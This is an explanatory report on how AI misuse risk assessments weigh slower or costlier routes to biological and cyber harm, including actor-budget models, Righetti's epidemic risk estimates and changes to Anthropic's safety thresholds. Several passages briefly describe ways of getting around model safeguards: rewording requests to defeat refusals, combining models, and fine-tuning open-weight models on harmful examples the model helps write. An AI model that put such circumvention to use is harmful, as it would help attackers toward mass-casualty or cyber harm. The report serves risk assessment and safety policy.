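# How misuse risk assessments treat slower or more costly routes to dangerous capabilities

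## What is a slower or more costly route, and why is it hard to assess?

A misuse risk assessment is a study of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could help someone deliberately cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon or shutting down a hospital's computers. Developers usually do one before releasing a model and use the findings to decide who gets access and how much protection the model needs.

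Assessors of misuse risk often find that someone could cause a harm only by a slower or more costly route, meaning one that takes more money, time, computing power or skill than most attackers have, or that carries a higher chance of getting caught. Such routes are hard to assess because the same route can raise or lower concern, depending on where in the assessment it appears.

### From threat actor to harm

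An assessor starts with a *threat actor*, a person, group or state that might try to cause harm, and traces a *route*, the sequence of steps the actor would take to gain the dangerous capability. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "threat profile" for the full description of the actor, the chain of tasks, the tasks where a model would help, and the resulting harm. A model may help with only a few of the tasks, and the others may need equipment, materials or a way to reach the victims. For each profile, the assessor then estimates how likely the harm is and how large it would be.

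*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and its companion on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), estimate risk from four quantities: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In a hypothetical case, twenty criminal groups each try twice a year to lock a hospital network's computers and demand a ransom. One attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success does $10 million of damage. The simplest version of the model multiplies the four quantities, so the expected damage is 20 × 2 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $20 million a year.

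That figure describes the *baseline*, which is what the actors could achieve without the AI system under assessment. In this example, the groups succeed once in twenty tries with the tools they already have. *Uplift* is how much the system improves the chance, speed or cost of success. If the system doubles the groups' success rate to one in ten, the doubling is the uplift. *Marginal risk* is the risk with the system minus the baseline risk, which here is $40 million minus $20 million, or $20 million a year.

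Besides better odds, the cyber study counts "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims) as forms of uplift, and a cheaper route can produce both. The usual way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, which one company, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines as comparing people who have access to a model with people who do not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating marginal risk in absolute terms because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

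A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protection. A developer might set one at the point where its model can guide an unskilled group through the whole hospital attack. *Elicitation* means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, such as by giving it a programming environment and fifty tries instead of just asking it one question. A *safeguard* is a measure that makes dangerous capabilities harder to use, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with an intrusion. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. One example is GLM-5.3, whose developer published the full weights only after vetted security partners had evaluated the model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

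### Five kinds of costly route

The oldest kind of slower or more costly route uses no AI. A ransom group without skilled intruders can hire some, and a state can pay for a laboratory. NIST cautions that existing tools may serve an attacker better than a general-purpose AI model, and that real-world risk may depend more on controls on physical materials than on the model.

An actor can also use a weaker model and make more attempts. If a model completes a task once in twenty tries, and the tries are independent, sixty tries give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This helps only an actor who can recognise a success and survive the failures, which is much easier on one's own computer than on a hospital's network. Better tools can substitute for extra tries. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, recounts findings by two evaluation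 organisations, Apollo Research and METR. Apollo observed that models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed once testers supply them. METR found that, on certain tasks, the choice of elicitation method (how testers draw out a model's abilities) made much more difference than the choice of model version.

Another route is to use a capable model that has safeguards and put more effort into getting around them. According to NIST, as of early 2025, models trained to decline harmful requests would often comply if an adversary reworded the request or added text to it. Attackers can also divide a job between models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how two models with different strengths can enable more harm together than either could alone.

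An actor can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues report that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that the attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they see this risk as concentrated among well-resourced actors. They sort actors into four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to groups with as much money and computing power as a developer. But once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, an ordinary user can download it with little of the team's effort or expense.

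Finally, an actor can wait, since a capability that only the most expensive model has this year may be available in a cheap one later. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a provider can quickly make a hosted model unavailable, but nobody can effectively withdraw weights after release. Someone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can therefore wait for better tools for using it.

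An actor can combine these routes. The ransom group might hire one specialist and use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed for tasks that a safeguarded model refuses.

### Where cost enters the assessment

If a costly route to a harm already exists, a new AI system looks less new against the baseline, because some actors could already cause the harm without it. Costly routes also matter after safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes an older distinction, common in safety-critical industries, between inherent risk, the level before any protective measures, and residual risk, the level that remains after them. The costly routes that safeguards leave open make up much of the residual risk.

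In the hospital example, suppose a group can already bring the network down for a million dollars by hiring specialists for a year, and a new model without safeguards could do the same job for twenty thousand. One assessor concludes that the model creates no new danger because the attack is already possible. Another concludes that the danger is established because the attack is feasible, some groups can already afford it, and the model would open it to many that have only twenty thousand dollars.

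Now the developer adds safeguards, and its testers estimate that an attacker could still get past them and finish the job for a million dollars in all. The first assessor is satisfied again, this time because almost no attacker will pay that much. But at the baseline he treated a million dollars as within attackers' reach, so his two judgements are inconsistent.

He could consistently argue that if getting past the safeguards costs as much as doing without the model, the safeguarded model adds little to what the groups could already do, so its marginal risk is small. That conclusion is reasonable, but the million-dollar attack is still possible. Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on its absolute level, which a comparison with the baseline doesn't measure.

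The argument that a model adds little risk because its capabilities exist elsewhere also often omits a qualifier. Tse and colleagues hold that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". A million-dollar route is neither cheap nor accessible for most groups. Williams and colleagues, writing about companies that compare their models with those of competitors, list three conditions for the reasoning to hold: attackers know about the alternative, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both. They rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely. All three seem at least as doubtful when the alternative is to spend a year hiring specialists.

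The baseline for comparison can also shift over time, and there is no agreed way to set it. A developer can compare its model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. Comparing only with existing models can hide a cumulative increase in risk. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, assessors can truthfully report a small increase each time, even though the total risk has risen by 63%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Fixing the baseline at a past year avoids it, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run.

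### The kinds of cost

So far we have given the cost of the hospital attack only in dollars, which is convenient but somewhat misleading. A route also takes time, computing power and skill, and carries a risk of detection. The five kinds of route differ in which of these they involve. The table gives tendencies rather than measurements.

| Route | Often cheap in | Often dear in |
|---|---|---|
| Older means without AI | Computing power | Skill and time; exposure, where the work involves hired people or controlled materials |
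| Weaker model, more attempts or better tools | Money per attempt | Total computing power; skill, if the actor must build the tools |
| Safeguarded model, more effort | Computing power, since the provider runs the model | Time; exposure, since the provider can monitor use |
| Open-weight model modified by the actor | Exposure, since the developer cannot observe use | Computing power and skill, for the largest models |
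| Waiting | Money and skill | Time |

An actor can trade some resources for others. Money buys computing power directly and skill through hiring, though each person hired might reveal the plan. Time is harder to buy. A group that wants to attack before a particular event cannot use a route that takes three years, whatever its budget, while the delay may matter little to a patient state programme.

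How slow or costly a route is also depends on what the actor already has. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno describes this using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials, access and people needed to get there, and almost every actor already has some of these. AI adds some of the missing rungs but not others. In his account, a capability becomes significantly dangerous when it widens the set of people who can reach the outcome, or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they reach it, and a dollar figure measures only part of that change.

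Two results he reports from biology show one cost falling while another stays put. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial put 153 participants in an actual laboratory, with AI models from mid-2025, and found no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. The models had made written knowledge cheaper. There was no clear sign that they had done the same for skill at the bench. (The trial is now more than a year behind the models, so it is weak evidence about current ones.)

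### Why testing does not settle the matter

Evaluators mostly cannot find out what a slower or more costly route yields by following it themselves. According to NIST, they may lack a real attacker's time, resources, infrastructure or niche expertise, and realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. A two-week test gives little direct evidence of what an actor could do in two years. In its draft, NIST therefore asks evaluators to account for this gap when they interpret results, and suggests a margin of safety for the extra time, resources and knowledge that attackers may have.

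The effort put into a test should at least match that of the actor in question. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that evaluators decide in advance how to match each type of attacker, using reworded prompts for one with basic skills, and further training of the model and purpose-built software for an expert. It also cautions that tests with a single session and a single user may understate what an organised group could accomplish. A finding that "the model cannot do this" applies only to the level of effort tested and does not establish what the model could do with more.

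Assessments can also overestimate risk. A model may do well on a written test but be of little use to an attacker who lacks a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk. It also describes a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly enable novices. That debate matters a lot for costly routes, because an expert may already have made most of the investment of time and money that would stop a novice.

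## Why might a costly route still be a serious risk, and why might it not?

If two routes lead to the same harm and differ only in price, the more expensive one is less dangerous because fewer people can afford it. But routes seldom differ only in price. Someone who can pay for an expensive attack may also be more skilled, more patient, or intent on doing more damage. Those differences can offset much of the protection that a high price gives.

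### The actor-budget model

An *actor budget* is the money, computing power, labour and time that a given threat actor can spend on a route. The calculation is much the same as for the hospital attack, except that it counts only the actors whose budgets cover the route:

expected harm per year = number of actors who can afford the route × chance that each tries in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success

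All the numbers in the example below are invented. A thousand actors can spend $10,000 and ten can spend $1 million. Each actor has a 1% chance of trying in a given year.

| Route | Actors who can afford it | Yearly chance of trying | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.5 |
| $1 million, same success rate | 10 | 1% | 5% | 0.005 |
| $1 million, more capable actors | 10 | 1% | 30% | 0.03 |

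A hundredfold rise in cost cuts expected successes a hundredfold if the richer actors are no more likely to succeed than the rest, but only about seventeenfold if they succeed 30% of the time. An average of 0.03 successes a year still gives roughly a one in four chance of at least one success over ten years. If each success on the expensive route does twenty times as much damage, that route has the higher expected harm.

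The 1% chance of trying is the shakiest assumption because it is the same for every actor. A high price might deter an actor who could afford it, while a state that has already decided to build a weapon will almost certainly try.

### How many actors a higher price removes

US wealth data suggest that the number of actors who can pay falls more slowly than in the example, where it drops in proportion to the rise in price. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used such data to estimate how many individuals could pay for a small private laboratory. He estimated that about 75% had more than $10,000 and about 50% had more than $100,000, though the second figure could be anywhere from 10% to 75%. On his central estimates, a price rise from $10,000 to $100,000 would exclude only a third of the people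 who could pay the lower price.

Higher prices exclude most individuals but not organisations. Righetti cites estimates, adjusted for inflation, that al-Qaeda had an income of about $30 million a year and spent about $900,000 on the September 11 attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Both could easily have afforded a route costing a million dollars.

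The objection that few actors can afford a costly route is sound only once somebody has counted them, and the count depends heavily on the price. The reply that those few are more capable needs checking too. Aum had plenty of money and still failed several times to produce biological weapons. An expert assessment by Rose and colleagues (2024), cited by Righetti, put the chance of succeeding with a pandemic pathogen at 0–5% for novices, 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and only 40–50% for somewhat capable groups. Skill raises the odds a great deal, but money seems to help mainly when it buys skill, which even heavy spending may not do.

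### Time and the chance of interruption

A slow route gives other people more time to notice the project. Suppose events that stop a project, such as an arrest or a supplier becoming suspicious, occur at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, or one every two years on average. The chance that a project is still running after *T* years is then exp(−0.5*T*), which is about 88% after three months and 14% after four years.

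If the $10,000 route takes three months and the $1 million route takes four years, expected successes become about 0.44 and 0.004 a year, again roughly a hundredfold gap. In this example, the delay restores nearly all the protection that the richer actors' skill had removed, which is the strongest argument for treating slowness as a safeguard.

A rate of 0.5 interruptions a year lies between the rates implied by data on terrorists' arrests. Righetti reports figures from Smith and colleagues (2015) on the time between a terrorist's first preparatory act and arrest. The average was 1,900 days for lone actors and 370 days for groups, and the time exceeded a year for 80% of lone actors and half of groups. If the rate is constant, those averages imply about 0.2 interruptions a year for lone actors and 1 for groups, so 46% of lone actors but only 2% of groups would complete a four-year project.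 Hiring people to speed up the work may therefore lead to an earlier arrest.

These numbers are rough. They cover a period that ends in an arrest, so they leave out anyone the police never arrested. Righetti adds that it is unclear how much illegal activity the lone actors engaged in during those years. The constant rate also doesn't quite fit the groups, since an average of 370 days would leave 37% of them active after a year, whereas half were reported to be.

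If nobody is watching, the rate is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance of going unstopped, however long the project takes. More often, people are watching some steps and not others. A four-year plan might consist mostly of lawful study and practice, with three months of conspicuous work at the end. If the rate is 0.5 during those three months and zero before them, the chance of going unstopped is 88%, the same as for the short project. Detection can also depend on luck. Inspectors found an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, because of a building violation; the authorities had not known what was inside. An assessor who relies on delay to reduce risk should therefore be able to say who would notice the project and at which step. If the project is retraining an open-weight model on private computers, the assessor may be unable to name anyone who would notice.

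### Who gives up

Some people also give up on long projects. Righetti combined case studies of terrorist plots, a survey of experts and forecasters, and some looser comparisons, including diets and New Year's resolutions. He concluded that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend one month, about 32% would spend three months, 8% a year and 4% two years. The range for two years is 1% to 20%.

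On these estimates, impatience stops more attackers than the police do. An interruption rate of 0.5 leaves 37% of projects running after two years, while only 4% of attackers are willing to work that long. (Multiplying the two would overstate the protection, because some of the plots behind the second figure ended in arrest.)

A survey by Righetti suggests that assessors who ignore routes that take a year would miss most of the estimated risk from one group, graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Righetti asked biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, how likely such a graduate would be to make a known virus in a laboratory after various amounts of effort. The median answer was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Fewer than one in ten would last a year, but those who did would account for 63% of all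 the successes.

Speeding up a slow route can increase the risk of misuse even if it gives no one a new ability. Righetti gives an invented example in which eight people are willing to work for one month and two are willing to work for three. One month's work has a 10% chance of success and three months' work has a 50% chance, so the expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.8. If an AI system lets people do three months' work in one, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to 5.

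### A model of lone-actor epidemics

Righetti uses these estimates of effort in a full risk model. The model covers one scenario, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a known virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six quantities, four of which he estimates separately for three groups of people. The table gives his central estimates without AI assistance, with 90% ranges in brackets, and the resulting yearly chance of an attack.

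| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Of those, would also overcome practical obstacles | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
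| Of those, would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.35% (0.02–6%) | 0.1% (0–2%) | 0.05% (0–1%) |

(The report's summary tables label the practical-obstacles figure as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

The remaining two quantities are a 20% chance (10–40%) that a release turns into an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths (100,000 to 10 million) if it does.

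The evidence behind these inputs varies a lot in quality. Counts of degrees are good, but the share of people who would try is close to guesswork, and Righetti expects it to be one of the hardest inputs to improve. One of his estimates of this share rests on a judgement that about two people in thirty years might have turned to an epidemic weapon if they could. Another assumes that attempts are about as frequent as publicly known attempts by Americans to assassinate a US president.

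He ran 100,000 simulations, each time drawing every input at random from its range. His central estimates were that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack (23,000–405,000), that the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.15% (0.02–1.4%), and that expected deaths were 2,000 a year (146–35,000). Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 rather than 2,000 because the reported figures are midpoints of lopsided distributions, and multiplying such midpoints usually doesn't give the midpoint of the product.

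The biology PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the table, yet they account for about 70% of the chance of an attack, so here a small number of capable people outweighs a very large number of less capable ones. But this group is small because of the years of training required rather than money.

Leaving aside any safeguards, Righetti then supposes that an AI system lets a further 10% of STEM graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps people plan the attack. He assumes that PhDs become twice as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and that twice as many people in the other two groups try because better odds attract more people. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million), but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to about 1% (0.15–13%), because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely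 try. Expected deaths reach 14,000 a year (1,200–305,000).

He also varied the inputs for STEM graduates alone. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who try to one in a million left them below 33,000. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000 a year. Making a costly route cheaper or easier is likely to raise both inputs, so an assessment that raises only one will underestimate the deaths.

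Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year (550–250,000). These figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read his estimates first. Individual answers varied much more, and for some inputs two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap at all.

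### Models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough that modellers can start from records of past attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the organisation SaferAI, describes how to use those records to estimate the four quantities in the hospital example. The team sorts attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and combines these with types of target and attack to get 560 possible scenarios. It then narrows them to a manageable set based on which are plausible and which have happened before, while keeping a few new ones.

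For each remaining scenario, the team estimates the baseline from past incidents. Experts then judge how an AI system would change each quantity. For example, they might suppose that a certain programming task is the hardest a system can reliably do, then estimate the chance that a criminal group with that system could write a particular kind of malicious software. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss and revise their answers, and a simulation like Righetti's combines the results into a range of yearly damage.

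To check the baseline figures, the team secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the check involved only one expert.

The method can miss some costly routes. Choosing scenarios that have happened before tends to exclude those that nobody has tried because they cost too much. The team also avoids steps whose outcome would send an attacker down a different path, which keeps the calculation simple but leaves out attackers who change their plans.

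It also focuses more on likelihood than on cost. The same paper describes a different approach by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who look for bottlenecks, the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and measure how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. This approach measures more directly whether an expensive attack is about to become affordable.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to organise the estimates, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. Changing the estimate of an attacker's budget could then update the chance of trying, the chance of success and the size of the target together. In the simple multiplication at the start of this section, an assessor has to remember to adjust each by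 hand.

### Extreme harm

An expensive route that rarely succeeds can still be a serious risk if each success does enough harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a success on the $10,000 route does $10 million of damage and one on the $1 million route does $10 billion. If there are 0.5 successes a year on the cheap route and 0.03 on the expensive one, the expected annual damage is $5 million from the cheap route and $300 million from the expensive one.

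But this reasoning can make almost anything look serious, because an assessor can always imagine a harm big enough to outweigh a small probability. Estimates of epidemic deaths, for example, can depend heavily on the worst cases. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

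We can't settle the matter from history either. No terrorist has caused an epidemic, which rules out a high rate of such attacks but doesn't help much in telling one low rate from another. If the yearly chance of such an attack were 0.15%, there would be a 93% chance of going fifty years without one. At seven times that rate, the chance would still be 59%.

Righetti considers the risk he estimates without AI much smaller than other public health priorities, and he thinks the AI scenario would justify targeted safeguards but not an overreaction. That moderate view seems about right for costly routes in general. Extreme harm is a good reason to estimate the other quantities before dismissing a route, but not a substitute for estimating them.

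### Switching between routes

When a developer or a government closes a cheap route, some attackers will look for another. In the invented example, the $1 million route produces 0.03 successes a year. Suppose there is also a $50,000 route that 300 actors can afford and that works 4% of the time. It would produce about 0.12 successes a year, four times as many. An assessor who misses this route and compares the closed $10,000 route only with the $1 million one will overestimate how much the closure reduced the risk.

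However, attackers sometimes switch to something less dangerous. After its biological weapons failed, Aum turned to the nerve agent sarin. Righetti suggests that many potential attackers won't spend long on biological weapons because easier methods exist, such as conventional explosives. A bombing kills far fewer people than an epidemic, so making the biological route harder reduces the harm even if the attack goes ahead.

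The risk depends largely on what the attacker wants. Someone seeking publicity may settle for a bomb, but someone who wants to kill hundreds of thousands of people has few substitutes and is more likely to switch to the next most dangerous route, even if it is slower or more expensive. Neither Righetti's model nor the cyber method includes a term for switching, so assessors have to judge how often it happens.

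### Actors with other means

Actors who can afford a costly route often have other ways to do the same thing, which keeps the marginal risk small. If the ten rich actors would succeed 30% of the time with their own specialists and 35% with AI, the system adds only 0.005 successes a year. This is partly why Righetti chose to study lone non-experts. He expected AI to make more difference to them, because skilled individuals and moderately funded groups can plausibly make such a virus already. But he describes his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI, and says that states and larger groups need separate analysis.

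An actor with other means may still use AI. Jackson and colleagues describe an investigation by the AI company Anthropic, which found in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. With state backing, the group presumably had human hackers available, so it probably gained speed and labour more than an ability it had lacked.

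That kind of help shows up in the number of attempts. If AI also lets the ten rich actors try five times as often, expected successes rise from 0.03 to 0.175 a year, and the system adds 0.145 instead of 0.005. The evidence here is one company's account of one campaign, and in cyberattacks, where repeating an attempt is relatively cheap. The effect would be smaller wherever each attempt needs scarce materials or months of laboratory work. Still, "they could do it anyway" answers only the question of whether an actor is able to attack. It leaves open how often. (Several companies build a version of this argument into their release rules, which the next section describes.)

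### Limited safety effort

Safety teams have limited time, so working on a costly route leaves less time for a cheap one. Suppose a month's work could prevent either a fifth of the successes on the $10,000 route, which is 0.1 a year, or all of those on the $1 million route, which is 0.03 a year. If each success does equal harm, the team should work on the cheap route, even though that leaves the expensive one unprotected.

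The answer reverses with the unequal harms used earlier. Preventing 0.1 successes a year at $10 million of harm each saves $1 million a year, while preventing 0.03 at $10 billion each saves $300 million. The argument from limited effort therefore supports ranking routes by how much harm the work would prevent, not by price.

Not every costly route needs a month's work. Roughly estimating who could afford the route, how long it would take and who might notice takes much less work than building a safeguard. The estimate is worth repeating because prices fall, and a drop from $1 million to $100,000 could make the route affordable to many more people.

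## Where do safety frameworks and laws draw the line on cost?

Companies and legislators use simple limits to decide which routes to dangerous capabilities count, and rarely estimate how many attackers could afford each route. A company may specify a kind of attacker, such as a science graduate or a team with millions of dollars, or compare its model with the tools available in an earlier year. Laws more often use an amount of computing power. Some of these limits determine whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, while others determine only which company is legally responsible for it. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both look like statements about cost.

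### One per cent of the training cost

The most explicit limit on cost appeared in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of the model's total training cost. That work could be extra training, better prompts or software tools, and Anthropic assumed it would use the best techniques the company knew of. For a model that cost $100 million to train, Anthropic would have had to consider what an attacker could do with it by spending less than $1 million.

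Anthropic thought an attacker could almost certainly undo a model's safety training within that 1%, so safety training could not keep a model below the threshold. Safety training mattered only later, when expert testers tried to get dangerous help from the version the company planned to release.

The rule's weakness is that it bases the limit on what the developer spent rather than on the attacker's budget. One per cent is $100,000 for a model that cost $10 million, which is a tenth of the budget of a ransom group with $1 million, but $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion, which is ten times that budget. The rule also doesn't account for time, so it treats $50,000 spent in two weeks the same as $50,000 spent over two years. It covers the cost of improving a model but doesn't clearly cover the cost of running it thousands of times on one task.

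For this rule, Anthropic measured the added risk against a strict baseline of search engines and textbooks. It left out other companies' language models, because otherwise each company could point to the others' dangerous models to excuse its own. A model's rating could still fall if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find by other means. Anthropic listed lower costs among the ways a model could raise the risk, so a model that only made an existing attack cheaper could still count. The threshold covered non-state attackers, except for about ten groups with a state's resources or backing, which Anthropic planned to address at higher levels.

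### Matching the attacker's effort

Anthropic dropped the 1% figure in October 2024. It also dropped a safety margin under which its tests were meant to raise the alarm while a model was still the equivalent of a sixfold increase in training compute away from the danger level. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. Anthropic instead committed to matching the effort it expected from potential attackers and to estimating informally how further research would change the results.

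The numerical rules had not worked perfectly in practice. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some tests in the first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best one. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company thought neither lapse had posed much risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes the replacement in more detail. Researchers could show that a model was safely below a threshold only if they failed to get sufficiently useful results from it, even with enough resources to indicate what realistic attackers could do. They had to test a version without safety training, in case someone stole the model or got around its safeguards. They also had to allow for later improvements that a "moderately resourced group" could make without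 building much special infrastructure or using confidential information.

Matching a realistic attacker's effort reflects the attacker's budget much better than spending a share of the training cost does, but it is harder for an outsider to check. Anyone with the accounts could verify that a company had spent 1% of the training cost. Whether its effort matched a realistic attacker's depends on which attacker the company had in mind and how much money and time it assumed that attacker had.

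Anthropic has sometimes set a limit based on the number of actors, much as in the actor-budget model. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it promised to protect certain models against. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one did not change the risk much. This argument is fair for a threshold about novices but would be weaker for one about state programmes, because a single theft could give a programme everything it needed.

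### From state programmes to scarce specialists

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, now called CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and has changed little. The higher one concerns new weapons and better-equipped attackers, and Anthropic has rewritten it twice since March 2025.

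| Version | Actor | Help that counts | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantial uplift, for example new designs, much faster work or far lower technical barriers | No scale given |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), February | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Significant help | Far beyond COVID-19 |
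| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Replaces a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The wording in the last row dates from version 3.3 (May 2026), and Anthropic lists no change to this threshold in version 3.4. Anthropic said it revised the wording to more closely match the threat it is concerned about.

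Two of the changes make the threshold easier to cross. The harm no longer has to go far beyond COVID-19, and a richer team needs less help to succeed. But the model must now let the team do, from start to finish, what the team could do only by recruiting one of the rare specialists if the best AI models were still those of 2023. Improvements since then therefore count in full, however many companies offer them, which avoids the "boiling frog" problem of comparing each model only with the last.

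For slower routes, the important change is that saving time may no longer count by itself. Suppose a model lets a team of experts finish a three-year project in one year. Under the March 2025 wording, that would have counted as substantially accelerating an existing process. Under the present wording, it might not count if the team still has to recruit a specialist with scarce expertise. A model can make a route much faster or less expensive without replacing that specialist.

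In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic said that the revision clarified what it had always meant and that its earlier arguments for why models fell short would still work. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes the passage and points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that regulators or outside reviewers might disagree. Anthropic's claim is plausible for models that were well short of both versions of the threshold, but the wording could decide the result for a model close to it.

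The only explicit price in Anthropic's current policy is in its threshold for automated AI research, not misuse. That threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. A price makes sense there because a company that automates its research has to keep paying for it. An attacker may need to succeed only once, and might accept a much higher price.

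### The Mythos 5 decision

In June 2026, soon after the revision, Anthropic judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model met the lower threshold but not the higher one, CB-2. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

These statements can both be true, because significant uplift is less than replacing a specialist. For example, a team with $5 million and ten recent PhDs might have a 5% chance of producing a new weapon on its own and a 15% chance with the model (the probabilities here are invented). Tripling the team's chance of success is a significant uplift, but the model has not replaced one of the world's few leading specialists, who would raise the chance to 40%.

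The example also shows a drawback of setting the threshold at replacement. If a success could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19, raising each such team's chance of success by ten percentage points is a large increase in risk, but it falls below the threshold.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the February version of the line. That version required a model to "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the June finding closely matches that wording. However, the harm also had to be far beyond that of COVID-19, and Anthropic does not specify in its summary of the finding how much harm such actors could cause with the model's help. The finding therefore doesn't show that the revision changed the result, but it is a reason not to take for granted Anthropic's description of the revision as only a clarification.

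Anthropic did much of what the higher threshold calls for, which is to extend existing protections to more kinds of request, even though the model didn't cross it. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. HLTH (2026), a health-technology outlet, reported that Anthropic considered its existing biological safeguards insufficient because of concern about "well-resourced malicious actors", and that it would send many biology and chemistry requests made to Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

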